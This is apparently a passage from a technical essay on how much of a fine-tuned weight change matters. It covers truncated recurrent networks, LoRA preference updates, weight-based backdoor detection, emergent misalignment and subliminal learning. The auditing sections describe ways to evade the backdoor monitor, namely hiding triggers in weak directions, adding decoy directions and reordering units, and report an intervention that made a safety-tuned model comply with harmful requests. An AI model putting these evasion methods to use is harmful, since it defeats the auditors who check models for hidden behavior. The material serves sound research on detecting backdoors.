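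The result extends to a second task, in which the agent navigates a two-dimensional maze with eight directions of movement. Rank 64 was enough for the maximum reward, with or without a cue. But at that rank the agent took less efficient routes than it did with the full network, and its location was harder to decode from its activity. Route efficiency and decoding both kept improving as more modes were restored.

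### Fifteen directions or 224

Hawes and Nolan conclude that accurate performance requires high-rank connectivity. However, another of their experiments suggests that the network needs many modes of this particular matrix, but that a different matrix of much lower rank would also work.

In that experiment, they restricted the network's activity to its leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most. At every step they replaced the activity $h$ with

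$$\tilde h = \mu + QQ^\top(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activity and the columns of $Q$ are the $n$ components they kept. The recurrent input at the next step is then

$$W\tilde h = (WQQ^\top)\,h + W(I - QQ^\top)\,\mu .$$

The matrix in the first term has rank at most $n$ and the second term is constant, so a network restricted to $n$ components is equivalent to one with a recurrent matrix of rank at most $n$ and a constant extra input. Fifteen components gave more than 99% of rewards at the training speeds, so a rank-15 matrix is enough there, whereas truncating $W$ requires keeping 224 modes. The new speeds required more than 35 components.

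The two counts can differ so much because the SVD of $W$ ranks directions by how strongly they would amplify an input, even if the network never produces it, while principal components come from the activity that occurs. ReLU units are never negative, so their average activity is above zero, and the later modes probably supply a steady input as well as corrections. Truncation deletes both. Losing a constant input would not easily explain why the single-step errors varied with speed, so the corrections seem to be real. But 224 is only an upper limit on the rank that the task needs.

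The share of variance a principal component explained was also a poor guide to its importance. The sixth component explained 4.1% of the variance in activity, but fixing it at its average value reduced uncued reward by 93%.

### What the starting weights may contribute

Hawes and Nolan truncated $W$, so their results do not measure the functional rank of $\Delta W$. Their networks started with PyTorch's default random weights, which have a strength of about $g = 0.58$ and full rank. Truncating a 512-unit matrix of this kind to rank 128 removes about 38% of its squared size, and truncating it to rank 224 removes about 15%. If the learned part relies on the random weights, performance will suffer no matter how simple the learned part is, as it did in the LSTM that classified movie reviews.

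The later modes could therefore matter either because training built many weak corrective connections or because it added a few directions that use speed signals already present in the random network. In both cases, a neuroscientist who kept only the leading modes of $W$ would miss part of the mechanism, but training would have made a high-rank change only in the first case.

The decisive control would keep $W_0$ intact, truncate $\Delta W$, and test the agent on uncued trials at all three speeds. If five or ten directions restored accurate stopping, the corrections would depend on the starting weights. If it took more than 128, training would probably have built the corrections. As with modular addition, the analysis would also need to check how much of $W_0$ survived weight decay during training. Repeating the test with the tail of $\Delta W$ replaced by random directions of equal strength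 would show whether the tail's specific patterns matter.

### Splitting a preference-tuned update

In language models, researchers have truncated the weight change itself. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained with rank-64 LoRA to favor some answers over others. It splits each matrix's change into a head, the 16 leading directions, and a tail, the remaining 48. Each part can be loaded into the original model separately.

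Across 12 combinations of model, training method and data, a few singular values grew much larger than the rest, but the tail of smaller values never disappeared. In the most closely tracked run, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest singular value grew from 0.0014 to 0.017, while the entropy-based effective rank fell only slightly, from 43.6 to 42.0 out of a possible 64.

To test what the parts do, Zhang and colleagues trained two adapters on synthetic problems that a program can grade. The "direct" run mostly used problems with short solutions, and the "deliberate" run used more multi-step problems. They tested the models on problems like those in training, problems requiring broader transfer, and trap problems designed to expose shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two ways of wording the problems.

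| Run | Part loaded | Familiar problems | Transfer | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct | Whole change | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct | Head only | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct | Tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate | Whole change | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Deliberate | Head only | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Deliberate | Tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

The tail had almost no effect on its own, while the head had a large effect that often differed from that of the whole change. In the direct run, the whole change improved the model's ability to solve familiar problems by more than half, but removing the tail and keeping only the head nearly eliminated that ability. In the deliberate run, the head alone did better on transfer than the whole change.

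We can't add up the effects of the parts, because the network is nonlinear. The head may push activity into a range where the model works badly unless the tail compensates. Part of the loss could also come from formatting errors, since the program graded only what the model wrote after a fixed marker.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the head from each run with the tail from the other. Both mixtures behaved almost the same as the head alone, with accuracy differing by about 3 points on average. The direct head with the deliberate tail differed from the complete direct adapter by 18 points. So the tail works only with the head it was trained with, much as the weight change in a small recurrent network works only with its random starting weights.

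They also restricted training by deleting either the head or the tail after every step. In the direct run, accuracy on familiar problems rose from 13.9% to only 16.3% with the head alone, compared with 27.8% for unrestricted training. This does not show that 16 directions are too few to learn the task, because a new direction usually starts out weak and the procedure can delete it before it grows. An ordinary rank-16 adapter would be a better test. Training with the tail alone is even less informative, because any direction that becomes strong enough to enter the top 16 is deleted at the next step.

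These small controlled experiments used LoRA, with a tail of 48 permitted directions, while full fine-tuning can change thousands. Cai and colleagues recovered nearly all of a reasoning gain from reinforcement learning using only the leading direction, so a strong dependence on the tail is not universal and has to be tested for each model and ability.

### Searching the weight change for hidden behavior

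The leading directions can reveal what a model has learned even if they are not enough to reproduce it. This is useful because companies often publish a model's weights but not its training data. A published model may have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears whenever the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) searched for such behavior by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original.

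The method takes the 20 leading output patterns of $\Delta W$ for two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix. As the model processes and generates text, a monitor measures the cosine between each token's activity and each of these patterns. It records the lowest and highest cosines in normal use and flags any text that produces a value outside that range.

A new text has a 1 in $n$ chance of being the lowest of $n$ similar texts and the same chance of being the highest. With $t$ directions, the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about

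$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 40 directions in each of 29 monitored layers and 45,000 earlier texts, this gives a rate of about 5%. The measured rate for the backdoor tests was below 1%, probably because an unusual text tends to be extreme in several directions at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and on models trained to suppress certain knowledge or content. The last column includes texts flagged only while the model was answering.

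| Fine-tuned change | Prompts flagged | Flagged by end of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, single trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, single trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Suppressed knowledge of Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% |
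| Suppressed knowledge of biological and cyber hazards | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Suppressed harmful content | 89.2% | 95.4% |

The results for full fine-tuning are the most relevant here, because the leading 20 directions revealed the triggers even though nothing limited the rank of the weight changes. On the models trained by reinforcement learning, an existing method that does not use the weights detected between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

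The paper's introduction gives detection rates of 93% to 100% for the backdoors, but the LoRA model with several triggers falls well below that range. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary text and widen the normal range. With unusual trigger words, the share of flagged prompts rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

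The full fine-tuning tests also favored the method, because half of the 1,252 training examples contained a trigger, which should have left a strong mark on the weights. For single triggers, the method flagged every test prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoor became reliable only at about step 250. It seems to have detected the trigger's mark before the harmful behavior was fully in place. A trigger that appears in one in a thousand examples of a large, varied dataset may leave a much weaker mark.

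Removing a direction from a model's activity tests whether that direction affects behavior. In the model with suppressed hazard knowledge, this restored 77% of the original performance on questions about biological hazards and 39% on cyber hazards. A direction can therefore control a behavior even when, as in this model, the monitor catches only about a third of the relevant questions. The model trained to block harmful content complied with 82% of harmful requests after the same kind of intervention plus a short addition to the prompt, up from 9.6%, so the method helps attackers as well as auditors.

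### Broad misbehavior from one direction

A low-rank change can have wide effects. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) later showed how to produce the effect with a rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) applies this setup to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training one rank-one adapter on data that contain risky financial advice.

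The adapter can have a large effect on the model despite its low rank. The setup multiplies $BA$ by 256, while the same study's rank-32 adapters use a factor of 2. With a large factor, the adapter's change along a single direction can outweigh much of what the original matrix does along it.

An auditor therefore cannot use the rank of a weight change to judge how much harm the change can do. But as with other LoRA results, the success of these adapters does not show how full fine-tuning stores the same behavior.

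### A preference that disappears at high rank

The limit on rank can affect which behavior a model learns. In subliminal learning experiments, researchers instruct a language model to love a certain animal and then have it write lists of random numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes comes to favor the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with different adapter ranks, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 10,000 lists per training set, then asked the second model about its favorite animal in 50 different ways. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the animal from the original instruction.

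| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The preference was strongest at a middle rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Raising the rank only adds to the possible weight changes, so training must have reached a different solution when more changes were available. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can either memorize the patterns in the numbers or adopt the preference that produced them, and that some ranks favor the second.

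When the preference transferred at ranks below 64, the adapter's first singular direction alone reproduced most of it. The preference also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. Turning the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the standard instructions preserved most of the effect. At rank 32, the model trained on the wolf data named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions from training and in 12.9% with no instructions. An audit without the original instructions could therefore miss almost all of the preference.

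These experiments do not fully support calling the transfer a "LoRA artifact." Nief and colleagues list only one learning rate, while Thinking Machines found that the best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of LoRA's. Nief and colleagues also set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which keeps the adapter's scaling factor at 1, so a higher rank can produce a larger total change at the same learning rate. Updates that are too large could contribute to the decline at high ranks. Tuning the learning rate for each rank and comparing models that fit the numbers equally well would separate the effect of rank from that of update size. The original study also found strong transfer in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

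The results show that a LoRA experiment may not predict what full fine-tuning on the same data would teach. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports a related difference in the weights, the intruder directions. Anyone checking whether a dataset is safe should therefore test it with the training method the final model will use.

### What an auditor can conclude

A suspicious leading direction can help an auditor decide which behavior to test. Zhong and Raghunathan found 26 directions related to emojis in Qwen 2.5 7B and one or two in each of two other models. When they tested the models on 50 prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, and the other two used them in 26% and 6%. An auditor can likewise find the texts that activate a direction, guess what it does, and test the guess. Removing the direction and running the model again shows whether the behavior depends on it.

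A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because a trigger can strongly activate a direction with a small singular value. Suppose 20 directions have a singular value of 1 and a backdoor uses a twenty-first with a singular value of 0.5. If ordinary text has a component of 1 along each direction's input pattern and the trigger has a component of 10 along the twenty-first, the backdoor changes the activity by 5 when triggered, while each of the other directions changes it by 1. A search of the top 20 directions would still miss the backdoor.

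An attacker who knows the method could deliberately create this situation by adding strong, harmless directions. Reordering the hidden units of the fine-tuned model would also hide the change, because the model would behave the same but its weights would no longer line up with the original's. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusually large difference between the two sets of weights would reveal the reordering. The method also needs the original weights, and searching a set of recorded conversations can reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger.

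A topic's absence from the leading directions is also hard to interpret. Political content made up 2% to 4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan examined seemed to concern it. The data may not have changed the model's behavior, or the change may lie outside the leading directions. One could distinguish these cases by putting political questions to the original model, the fine-tuned model and a version of the fine-tuned model that keeps only the leading directions.
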